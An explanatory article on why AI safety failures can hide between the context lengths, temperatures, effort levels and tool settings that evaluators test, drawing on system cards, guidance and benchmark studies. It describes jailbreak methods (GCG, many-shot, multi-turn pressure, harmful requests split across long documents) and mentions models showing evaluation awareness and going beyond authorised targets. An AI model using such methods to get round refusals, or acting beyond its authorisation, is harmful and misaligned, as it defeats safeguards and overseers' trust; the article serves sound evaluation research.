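# Finding AI safety failures between the settings that evaluators test

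## What does it mean for a safety failure to lie between tested settings?

A large language model is a program that continues text. To evaluate its safety, testers send it requests and check whether it does anything harmful in reply. They also choose how much text comes with the request, how random the reply is, how long the model may work and which outside programs it may use. Each of these choices is a setting, and a full combination of settings is a configuration. Nobody can test every configuration, so evaluators usually draw up a fixed list, called a grid, before they begin. A safety failure lies between tested settings when the model fails at untested configurations between those on the grid.

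Gaps between tested settings do little harm when behaviour changes slowly. If a model gave unsafe replies 1% of the time at one tested point and 3% at the next, and the rate rose evenly between them, the two measurements would describe the gap well enough. Gaps become a problem when they contain a cliff, a large change in the rate of unsafe behaviour over a small change in a setting.

### The settings

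Language models read and write in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A model writes its reply one token at a time, working out each token from the text before it. Context length is the amount of text, in tokens, that the model has available as it writes. According to *Context windows*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, the model's output and reasoning count toward the limit on context length, as does everything in the request, including standing instructions, earlier messages and documents. Anthropic's current flagship models hold up to a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick* by the comparison in Anthropic's *parametric memory and context*.

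Temperature controls the randomness. The model assigns a raw score $z_i$ to every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write it with the temperature $T$ as a divisor:

$$P_T(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model receives a harmful request and only three tokens can open its reply: "Sorry" with a score of 2, "Well" with 1 and "Sure" with 0. At temperature $T = 0.5$, their probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. At $T = 1$, they are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The change in temperature alone makes "Sure" more than five times as likely. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so one unlikely token can change the rest of the reply.

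At $T = 0$ the formula would divide by zero, so software usually takes the highest-scoring token every time instead. Replies can still differ between runs. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network in which nine countries and the European Union work on testing methods, attributes this to causes outside the sampling, such as how a provider batches requests. Outsiders cannot change the temperature on some newer models. According to Real Python, a programming tutorial site, Anthropic's interface rejects any value except 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6.

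Elicitation effort covers the tokens, reasoning, attempts, prompting and supporting software that testers use to draw out what a model can do, and it varies widely. The main experiment in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gave models between 5 million and 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual budgets, and allowed up to 999 submissions within each attempt. Runs that long can overflow the context window, so the software replaced earlier material with a summary whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens.

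Tool access determines whether the model can do anything besides write. A tool is an outside function, such as a web browser or a program that executes code. A model that uses tools in a loop and chooses its own next step is called an agent, and the software that manages the loop is its scaffold. Switching on a tool also makes the context longer, because tool definitions and results count toward it, so these two settings are not fully separate.

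A refusal is a reply in which the model declines the request, and the refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that it declines. The judge that labels each reply may be a person, a simple program or another language model. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) gave agents harmful tasks of several steps and scored both whether a judge model saw a refusal and how much of the harmful task the agent completed. An agent that accepts a task but carries it out badly scores low on both, so the absence of a refusal does not always mean that the agent completed the harmful task.

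Judges also make mistakes, which is why NAAIMES asks evaluators to check automatic judges against human labels on a sample. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes an extreme case from a multiple-choice test of security knowledge. The test limited replies to 5 tokens, but the service running GPT-5.4 accepted no limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests returned error messages. The scoring program searched the error text for the letters A to D and recorded an accuracy of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, accuracy was 81.4%. On a graph, this difference would look like a cliff, although the model did not cause it.

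### The failure rate as a function

Write $x$ for a configuration: for instance, a context of 40,000 tokens, a temperature of 1, high reasoning effort and a web browser. The failure rate at $x$ is

$$p(x) = \Pr(\text{the judge labels a run unsafe} \mid \text{configuration } x),$$

where a run is one execution of the model on one prompt, drawn from whatever population of prompts the evaluator cares about. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, uses a close relative of this definition. It has a separate failure probability for each combination of model, prompt and temperature, and it treats each run as the toss of a biased coin. Averaging over prompts and letting the other settings vary as well gives $p(x)$.

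The evaluator then picks a limit $c$, say 5%. The failure region is the set of configurations where the failure rate exceeds this limit, $F = \{x : p(x) > c\}$, and the failure boundary is the edge of that set. Reliability engineers define failure in a similar way. *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (2025) uses a "limit-state function" $g(x)$ of variables such as material properties, dimensions and loads. The design is safe where $g(x)$ is above zero and fails where it is zero or less. Setting $g(x) = c - p(x)$ applies this definition to language models, except that configurations where $p(x)$ equals $c$ count as failures under $g$ but are not in $F$. An engineer's simulation typically returns the value of $g(x)$ in a single run, whereas a single run of a language model shows only whether that run was safe,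 so estimating $p(x)$ at even one configuration takes many runs.

The meaning of "between" depends on the kind of setting. Temperature is continuous, so there is always another value between any two. Context length and token budgets increase in whole tokens, but the steps are small enough to treat as continuous in practice. The choice of scale also matters. Test lengths of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, but nine-tenths of all the lengths up to 100,000 lie in the last gap. A tester adding a point in the middle of that gap could reasonably choose either 55,000, the midpoint on a linear scale, or about 31,600, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

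Reasoning effort often comes in named steps, which are ordered but have no defined distances between them. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists "xhigh" as a new level between "high" and "max". A tester who tries only "high" and "max" therefore leaves one setting between them untested. Users can't select anything between "high" and "xhigh".

Scaffolds are categorical, so there are no intermediate values between them. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compares direct queries with a map-reduce scaffold, which splits a job into parts and combines the results, and reports that the share of safe responses was 7.3 percentage points lower under map-reduce. No setting lies halfway between the two. With a setting of this kind, untested failures can occur only in an option that nobody tried or in an untried combination with other settings. Tool sets are a partial exception, because one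 can contain another. Access to a browser alone can reasonably be placed between no tools and a browser plus code execution.

### Three shapes of hidden failure

A hypothetical assistant has a failure rate of 30% inside its failure region and 1% everywhere else, and the limit is 5%. Evaluators test it at 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, using enough prompts and runs to measure each rate exactly. The table shows their results for three failure regions.

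| Where the assistant fails | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold: at every length above 40,000 tokens | 1% | 1% | 30% |
| Band: only from 30,000 to 50,000 tokens | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Interaction: above 40,000 tokens with code execution on; tested with it off | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| The same interaction, tested with code execution on | 1% | 1% | 30% |

If the failure occurs at every length past some threshold, the test finds the failure but not where it begins, which could be anywhere between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens. A company that responded by capping the context at 50,000 tokens would still be selling a product that fails. If the evaluators had stopped at 10,000 tokens, they would have seen nothing wrong.

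The tests miss the unsafe band completely, and adding one at a million tokens would not help. Two opposite trends are enough to produce an unsafe band with safe behaviour on both sides. An unsafe run on a harmful task requires the model to accept the task and be able to do it. Suppose that the model refuses 99% of harmful requests at 10,000 tokens and completes 95% of those it accepts, so the failure rate is about 1%. At 40,000 tokens it refuses 60% and completes 75% of the rest, so the failure rate is 30%. At 100,000 tokens it refuses half, but the long context confuses it so much that it completes only 2% of those it accepts, and the failure rate is back at 1%.

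Hadeliya and colleagues measured both refusals and task performance after padding tasks with irrelevant text. Grok 4 Fast refused less often as the padding grew, while its performance even on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens. Refusal rates do not always move in one direction. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens of random padding, but was lower again at 800,000.

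An interaction is easy to miss because testers who can run only a few tests tend to change one setting at a time. They might try the three lengths without code execution, then switch code execution on at 1,000 tokens. All four tests would show 1%, because the failure occurs only when a long context is combined with code execution. Testing every combination would catch this failure, but it would take six tests instead of four. The number of combinations multiplies with each further setting, and ten settings with three values each make 59,049 configurations.

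### Too few prompts and too few runs

A model can also pass a test run at the exact configuration where it is unsafe. The evaluators may have used the wrong prompts. Broadwater found that a small subset of prompts accounted for most of the failures, and a short list of prompts can easily miss such a subset. Or they may have run the right prompt too few times. If a prompt produces an unsafe reply 30% of the time, three runs will all be safe about 34% of the time, since $0.7^3 = 0.343$.

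When Broadwater ran each prompt three times at temperature zero, 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failure. With up to 100 runs per prompt, many prompts that had looked safe failed occasionally, and for most prompts, estimates of how often they failed settled only after about 20 to 50 runs. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) varied both the random seed and the temperature. More than half of 876 prompts received the same label every time, but 14.3% fell below the paper's threshold for stable behaviour.

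Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that separates the two sources of error. If evaluators use $n$ independently drawn prompts and run each one $K$ times, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{V_{\text{prompts}} + V_{\text{runs}}/K}{n}.$$

Here $V_{\text{prompts}}$ measures how much true average scores differ between prompts, and $V_{\text{runs}}$ measures how much the result for a single prompt varies from run to run. In Miller's example, the true averages are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so $V_{\text{prompts}} = 1/12$ and $V_{\text{runs}} = 1/6$. Repeating each prompt endlessly would then remove two-thirds of the variance, and only adding more prompts could reduce the rest. Which source is larger has to be measured. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that variation between runs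 was usually larger than variation between questions.

Neither remedy shows how the system behaves between tested settings. If $n$ and $K$ grew without limit, the evaluators of the invented assistant would learn its exact failure rates at 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, but nothing more about its failure rate at 40,000 tokens. Attempts to reduce noise can also change the configuration being tested. Miller warns against lowering the temperature to do this because it changes what the evaluators are measuring. In one of the paper's examples, the expected score is 2/3 at temperature 1 and 3/4 at temperature 0.

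To learn about a gap, evaluators have to test inside it or assume something about how fast $p(x)$ can change. Anyone who concludes from three good results that a model is safe up to 100,000 tokens has made such an assumption, probably without noticing. How risky the assumption is depends largely on how wide a failure region is compared with the gaps in the grid. Surrogate models such as Gaussian processes at least make the assumption explicit, since they attach an uncertainty to every prediction about an untested configuration.

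## Which settings do safety evaluators test?

When AI companies summarise their safety tests, they mostly describe conditions that differ in kind, such as whether safeguards are on or off, whether the test uses one message or a whole conversation, and whether the model uses a coding tool or a web browser. They mention numerical settings such as temperature and context length less often. In July 2026 an international network of governments asked evaluators to record the numerical settings they use, but did not ask them to test values between those settings.

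### System cards

When developers release a major model, they usually publish a system card, a document on the model's training, abilities and test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model. Both use the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but Fable has extra safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic tested Mythos to learn what the underlying model can do and Fable to learn what ordinary users would get, and the card labels each result with the version tested.

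In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, both in single requests and in longer conversations. The system prompt there (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) includes safety instructions. Companies that build products on a model can write their own system prompts, so the better results may not apply to them. Anthropic's executive summary does not give the context length, temperature or effort level for these tests.

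The table also includes conditions from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, an outside group that tests models for biological risks. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals.

| Tester and model | Conditions that the tester reports |
|---|---|
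| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Full or relaxed safeguards; single requests and conversations; claude.ai's safety instructions; agents that write code or operate a computer |
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 | Single requests and conversations; agents that write code or operate a computer, without the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in production |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Fixed and multi-turn jailbreaks; agent tasks; images; a broken search tool; a simulation of traffic from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent |
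| SecureBio, GPT-6.2 Astra | Biological classifiers off; all biological safeguards off; full production safeguards |

Tests modelled on real use, such as OpenAI's traffic simulation, differ from a grid because they cover each setting roughly as often as people choose it. They should therefore estimate everyday failure rates well but are likely to miss failures in combinations of settings that people rarely use.

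Testers report numerical settings for some results. According to Forkast, a trade news site, the testing organisation Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort. Digital Applied (2026) reports that the standard protocol for coding scores in the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 was maximum effort, default sampling and an average over five trials. Maximum effort is a natural choice for these tests because they measure capability, but it does not always produce the best performance. In the change log of that card (*System Card*, 2026), Anthropic corrected the effort level at which Fable 5 performed best on a test called Vending-Bench from "max" to "high".

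A single configuration can involve two models. Digital Applied notes that in 20.9% of Fable 5's trials on Terminal-Bench, a coding benchmark, a safety refusal made the system switch to the older Opus 4.8 partway through. A score for Fable 5 with its safeguards on therefore partly measures Opus 4.8.

Both companies acknowledge that their tests may miss failures in other settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page reports a new test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. It gives failure rates of 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Six days after publishing the Astra system card, OpenAI added a warning to the card's alignment section that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". By "settings", OpenAI probably meant situations in general, but the warning applies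 equally to context lengths and token budgets. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a similar limitation, that some forms of misalignment that depend on context may be harder to find, and more harmful, than the company expects.

### Academic benchmarks

Academic researchers usually test a narrower range of conditions. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, March 2025) reviewed the field's methods. The common datasets held only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, generally short, single-message and in English. Some researchers used as few as 40 of these prompts, often without explaining how they chose them. Most researchers ran models at temperature zero (greedy decoding). They had no agreed length for the replies they judged, although length affects the results. Jailbreak papers usually reported results for one attack budget, typically the one with the highest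 success rate.

Beyer and colleagues also criticised researchers for not standardising chat templates and quantization, and for often not reporting them clearly. A chat template is the pattern of markers that software puts around each message to separate the user's words from the model's. Quantization stores a model's weights with less numerical precision to save memory.

To measure the consequences, Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with several versions of the software. The attack, GCG, automatically searches for a string of tokens that makes the model comply with a harmful request. They checked the model's reply at each step of the search and counted the attack as successful if any reply was harmful. The baseline used Meta's recommended template, 16-bit weights and a strict filter on the tokens the search could use.

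| Change from the baseline | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| Template from the Hugging Face software library | 85% |
| Filter from nanoGCG, a standard version of the attack | 78% |
| Filter that allows non-ASCII characters | 73% |
| 8-bit weights | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

A researcher could reasonably have chosen any of these versions. Among those with a system message, the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. That difference is large enough to make a useless defence look effective if its developers tested it with one template and the undefended model with another. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, but chance is a much less plausible explanation for the drop to 47%. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes on 150 prompts give a 95% confidence interval from 41.7% to 58.3%.

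That drop also shows how hard it is to guess the direction of an effect. Removing the system message made Llama harder to break, whereas adding safety instructions to the system prompt improved Claude's behaviour. The results are compatible because the two messages differed in content, but a tester who had seen only one result could easily have mispredicted the other.

The choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of template. Beyer and colleagues had two popular judge models label about 5.3 million replies. The attack success rates based on the two judges' labels differed by up to 25 percentage points for particular attacks and up to 24 points for particular models. Two groups that test the same model in the same configuration can therefore report quite different failure rates if they use different judges.

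### What official guidance asks for

In the United States, the main official guidance is AI 800-2, a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft in January 2026, describes the draft's practices as preliminary and voluntary. The draft covers sensitivity analyses, which measure how much a result changes when evaluators change a choice such as prompt wording. It also treats the number of trials per question as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

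The Princeton researchers asked NIST to go further and make repeated runs and tests under varied conditions a basic requirement. They had evaluated 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs of each task. Agents often coped well with technical faults such as timeouts, but failed when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Evaluators who tested only the conditions that seemed most dangerous could easily have missed this weakness. The researchers proposed rewording prompts, rearranging data and simulating faults, but did not propose varying context length, temperature or token budget.

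The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) builds on the NIST draft. NAAIMES asks evaluators to document and justify the temperature, report the reasoning effort, and record which company served the model and whether safeguards were on. The company matters because two providers may offer the same model with different context lengths or levels of quantization. NAAIMES also asks evaluators to run each question several times and document the number of runs.

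Strong elicitation is the other main demand. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators explore a model's behaviour on two to five questions, then adjust prompts and settings on a tuning set of 70–80% of the questions, and use the remaining 20–30% only for the final result. It refers readers to the UK AI Security Institute's elicitation protocol for more detail. Evaluators should also record the settings they tried and discarded.

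An evaluator who follows this advice may run a model at many configurations, but the aim is to find one that shows the capability of interest. The model may be least safe at a different configuration. At 10,000 tokens, the hypothetical assistant in the previous section was more capable and refused far more harmful requests than at 40,000. Evaluators who tuned for capability would choose the shorter context and miss the unsafe, longer one.

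NAAIMES suggests worst-case statistics for risk assessments, which is closer to searching for failures. But evaluators can't infer from the worst result among tested configurations how a model will behave in untested ones. The guide also mostly covers capability tests and excludes many evaluations that could find an unsafe region, including refusal tests, agent evaluations and tests of how a model tends to behave.

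The European Union's rules may offer a stronger basis for questioning gaps between tested settings. According to NAAIMES, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to show that their evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that results carry over from the test to real use. A company that tested its model at three context lengths could then be asked why those results should hold for customers who use other lengths. As NAAIMES describes it, the requirement does not specify how many settings to test or how far apart they may be.

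### What companies have promised

Many AI companies have published safety frameworks, policies that set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve of these frameworks on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. One criterion was how well a company justified the thoroughness of its elicitation, including whether its methods matched those of realistic attackers. OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 75%, and five companies scored zero.

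Companies scored lower on their plans for dealing with improvements after training, such as fine-tuning, better scaffolds and new tools. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. Microsoft promises in its framework to re-evaluate models at least every six months to account for such improvements. A new scaffold adds configurations that did not exist when the company first tested its model, so a company without a plan for retesting may never examine them.

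Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, and a company may test more than it has promised. The lack of numerical limits is harder to excuse. No company scored above 10% for setting measurable safeguard thresholds, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Without a published limit, outsiders can measure a model's failure rate in a given configuration but cannot tell whether it breaches the company's own standard.

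### Why evaluators test so few settings

The most obvious reason to test few settings is the computation each one requires. According to Beyer and colleagues, GCG with its default settings passes text through the model 256,000 times for a single harmful prompt. Repeating the attack at a second context length or temperature would roughly double the work. Evaluators also have little time. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, delivered preliminary findings four days later and received updated versions on 6 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. NAAIMES treats it as an open question which tests evaluators with limited resources should prioritize.

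Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that small tests let researchers try out ideas quickly, and that 50 prompts can be enough to reveal a large effect. They also cite evidence that 100 well-chosen questions can approximate a model's score on a general-knowledge test of more than 15,000. But that method estimates an average, to which a narrow failure region may contribute almost nothing. Some of the effort that small tests save is also lost to the field as a whole, because researchers often have to repeat earlier experiments under their own conditions to compare results.

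Evaluators also test few configurations so that they can compare models. If they test one model at a temperature of 0 and another at 1, they cannot tell whether a difference in safety comes from the models or from the temperatures. NAAIMES requires identical scoring for every model but is more flexible about how the models produce their answers, since a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. Comparability requires testing every model in the same configurations, but there can be many of them. Comparability is a more serious objection to adaptive sampling, which would usually choose different configurations for different models. Evaluators could address this by running a small common grid on every model and using the rest of their budget for the adaptive search.

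Evaluators also have good reason to focus on the configuration people will use. If a company sells a customer-service assistant with a fixed system prompt, a fixed temperature and a cap on context length, failures outside those limits matter less to its customers. This argument doesn't justify testing with greedy decoding, however, because deployed chatbots generally sample their replies. It is also weaker for general-purpose models, which have no single deployed configuration. For example, users of Claude Fable 5.2 can switch on an optional fast mode, according to Anthropic's launch page, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

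Testing only the deployed configuration can also hide a weak layer of protection. In SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, every version with full production safeguards refused the requests in a benchmark on evading biological screening. When OpenAI switched off the separate classifiers that look for dangerous biological content, an early version of the model rarely refused. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. If SecureBio had tested only the production system, it would have seen only refusals and missed that the protection depended almost entirely on the classifiers.

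## Does safe behaviour change abruptly as the context grows?

Longer contexts often make language models less safe, but many studies have tested too few lengths to show how abrupt the change is. The steepest drop in the padding experiments below was in one model's ability to complete tasks, including harmless ones. Refusals rose with length in some models, fell in others and barely changed in a few. In several experiments, the context's content mattered more than its length.

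### Padding harmful tasks with extra text

The simplest way to test the effect of length is to keep the task fixed and add irrelevant text. Hadeliya and colleagues did this with harmful and harmless tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives agents simulated tools, such as a search engine or a social media account. Every task included step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to call first, so failures were more likely to come from the added text than from the task's difficulty.

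The padding ranged from 1,000 to 200,000 tokens and came in four types: random tokens, fiction, factual text related to the type of harm, and descriptions of other tasks that the agent should ignore. It went either before or after the task description. The table shows the results for random tokens placed after the task.

| Model and advertised context limit | Refusals of harmful tasks | Performance on harmless tasks |
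|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, 1 million tokens | Rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast, 2 million | Fell from about 80% | Dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, then to zero at 200,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 128,000 | Changed little at first, then jumped near the model's limit | Fell by about 10 percentage points |
| GPT-5, 400,000 | Stayed high up to 150,000 tokens, the longest padding tried | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest padding tried |

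Hadeliya and colleagues report in their abstract that Grok refused about 10% of requests at 200,000 tokens, but in their results section they describe the rate as half the original 80%, which would be about 40%. The rate fell by either figure, but the size of the fall is unclear.

Grok refused less often at 200,000 tokens, but this did not make it more harmful in this test because its performance on harmful tasks collapsed too. It would therefore look less safe by refusal rate alone, but safer by completed harm alone. The loss of refusals still matters because a later model might keep its abilities at that length but refuse just as rarely, and would then complete more harmful tasks.

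GPT-4.1-nano refused more often as the context grew, while its performance on harmless tasks halved over the same range. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of these refusals. Its refusals later fell at 800,000 tokens, but it did not complete more harmful tasks, because its abilities had declined further.

Grok's collapse is the best candidate for an abrupt change in these results, but the experiment locates it only to within 50,000 tokens. Performance could have dropped within a few thousand tokens or declined steadily across that range. GPT-4.1-nano's refusals rose more gradually overall, but in some categories, including financial fraud, they jumped at around 50,000 tokens, earlier than in others. An average over categories can therefore look smoother than the behaviour in any one of them.

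The type and position of the padding also changed the results. GPT-4.1-nano did best on harmful tasks when the padding was fiction, followed by related factual text, random tokens and other tasks. For both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok, performance declined more slowly when the padding came before the task. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that models handle instructions better when they are close to where the work begins. A tester who varies length with one type of padding in one position therefore covers only a small part of the possible long-context configurations. For example, a 100,000-token chat history differs in both type and position from a 100,000-token document pasted in after the request.

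A few refusals came only after the agent had started work, and for Grok the share of late refusals grew as the context grew. An agent that refuses late might already have gathered information for a harmful task, but the judge would still record a refusal.

GPT-5's stability shows that long contexts do not always make models refuse less. It is weaker evidence about how context length affects completed harm, because GPT-5 refused so often that there was little harm to measure. Comparisons between the four models are also imprecise, partly because Hadeliya and colleagues used a stricter judge for GPT-5 after the standard one missed refusals in which the model offered a harmless alternative. They also could not separate the models' own behaviour from filters added by the companies serving them.

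### Harmful aims that the model has to infer

In AgentHarm, the task description tells the agent what to do. A long document can also contain a harmful aim that becomes clear only when the reader connects several passages. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) split each of 100 harmful requests into fragments, none of which gave the whole request. They scattered the fragments through text from books and ended with a neutral question. For comparison, they also hid each whole request in the same kind of text.

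The study tested 15 models with 0, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens of added text. A judge model scored each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5, for fully carrying out the harmful request, counted as unsafe. The "safety ratio" is the share of responses scored below 5, so it counts botched attempts as safe along with refusals.

On average, adding text made the models less safe, but it had a much smaller effect than making them infer the aim of the request. When the request appeared whole, the average safety ratio was 100% with no added text, 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000. When the request was split and the models had to infer its aim, the ratio was 55%, 43% and 42% at the same lengths. Splitting the request therefore lowered the ratio by 45 percentage points before any text was added, and the added text lowered it by another 13, 12 of them by 16,000 tokens.

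These averages combine models that behaved quite differently. The table gives safety ratios for six of them, averaged over the three ways Fu and colleagues split the requests.

| Model | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 91% | 58% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 60% | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 74% | 71% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 50% | 61% |
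| Qwen3-next-80b-thinking | 44% | 64% | 60% |

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were least safe at the middle length, so a tester who tried only the shortest and longest contexts would have missed their worst results. GPT-5.1's safety ratio was 11 points lower at 16,000 tokens than at 64,000. Each figure is based on 300 cases, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, although the 300 cases come from only 100 requests. Qwen3-next became safer as the text grew. Among requests that appeared whole, Gemini 3 Flash's ratio fell the most, from 100% to 72% and then 55%, so length alone can make some models much less safe.

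Fu and colleagues repeated the exercise with harmless aims to check whether the models were losing the ability to connect the fragments. GPT-oss-20b worked out at least 95% of these aims at every length, but its average safety ratio with harmful fragments fell from 89% with no added text to 48% at 64,000 tokens. This is more dangerous than what happened with Grok, which lost that ability along with its refusals.

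The effect of length also depended on how much the model reasoned before answering. At low reasoning effort, GPT-oss-120b's safety ratio fell from 72% with no added text to 12% at 64,000 tokens. At high effort, it fell from 92% to 63%. A tester who used only high effort would have seen a fall less than half as large as the one at low effort.

### How steady evidence can produce a sudden change

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe mathematically one way a longer context can abruptly change a model's behaviour. They filled the context with examples of an assistant answering questions as a particular character, such as a psychopathic one, and measured how likely the model was to give that character's answer to a new question.

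Bigelow and colleagues' model treats the context as evidence. It starts from the odds of the behaviour, which are the probability that it occurs divided by the probability that it does not. At a probability of 50%, the odds are 1 and their logarithm, the log-odds, is 0. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs, each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds, so it adds to the log-odds. If every example added the same amount, the log-odds would rise in a straight line with the number of examples, $N$. Earlier experiments had found diminishing returns, so in the model the total evidence grows as $N^{1-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

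They also changed the model's behaviour by activation steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the numbers that the model computes internally. The strength of the steering is $m$. The log-odds of behaviour $c$ given context $x$ are then

$$\log o(c \mid x) = a m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $b$ is the starting log-odds, $a$ measures the effect of steering and $\gamma$ measures the strength of the evidence. The logistic function converts log-odds back into a probability:

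$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\log o(c \mid x)}}.$$

Suppose there is no steering ($m = 0$), and that $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. The evidence then equals the square root of the number of examples.

| Examples in the context | Log-odds | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 4 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | −2 | 11.9% |
| 36 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 64 | 2 | 88.1% |
| 100 | 4 | 98.2% |

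The log-odds rise by 2 from each row to the next, which adds less than two percentage points to the probability at the top of the table and 38 points in the middle. The logistic curve is nearly flat close to 0% and 100% and steepest at 50%, so the model's behaviour can change quickly at 36 examples without anything special happening inside the model there.

Setting the log-odds to zero gives the crossover point, the number of examples at which the behaviour becomes more likely than not:

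$$N^* = \left[-\frac{a m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

In this example, $N^* = 6^2 = 36$. Steering that lowers the log-odds by 2 moves the crossover to $8^2 = 64$, and steering that raises them by 2 moves it to $4^2 = 16$. A modest change in one setting can therefore move a failure boundary a long way along another setting.

An evaluator who tested this model with 0 and 4 examples would find failure rates of 0.2% and 1.8%. Both rates are low, but on the log-odds scale the model is already a third of the way from the first rate to 50%. Plotting log-odds instead of failure rates could therefore give early warning of a steep rise, though telling 0.2% from 1.8% takes hundreds of runs. The evaluator would also need to test at least three context lengths to estimate $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$.

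Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with up to 128 examples of each of five characters. For steering strengths left out when fitting the formula, the correlation was 0.98 between predicted and measured probabilities and 0.97 between predicted and measured crossover points. Results at some steering strengths can therefore predict the crossover at others. A safety evaluator has more need to know whether results from short contexts can predict the crossover in much longer ones, which is a harder question.

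The experiments also used yes-or-no questions and fitted the formula to averages over many contexts, so behaviour may change at quite different points for individual prompts. The formula describes contexts that contain evidence for a behaviour. Random tokens and novels contain little evidence that the model should comply with harmful requests, so the formula does not readily explain what happened to Grok. It better suits many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the context with examples of an assistant complying, and may also apply to a conversation in which the model has already made concessions.

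### Conversations that grow turn by turn

Models can give fewer safe replies as a user keeps pursuing a harmful request. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had one copy of a model play such a user while another copy replied. They tested three models with public weights on two harmful requests. Between 85% and 100% of first replies were safe, but the range fell to 38–61% by the eleventh message after the opening request and to 15–44% by the 101st.

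Most of the decline in safe replies came early. For one of the requests, GPT-OSS-20B's rate of safe replies fell by 44 points over the first eleven messages and by only 18 over the next 90. The decline generally began around the third or fourth message, so a test that sends a single request would miss it.

The simulated user's messages tended to become less openly harmful later in the conversation, while the model's replies kept getting worse. The model's earlier concessions may have made further ones more likely. Salmani and Lewis do not claim to have shown this, because length, repetition and earlier replies all changed together. They also relied on a single judge model.

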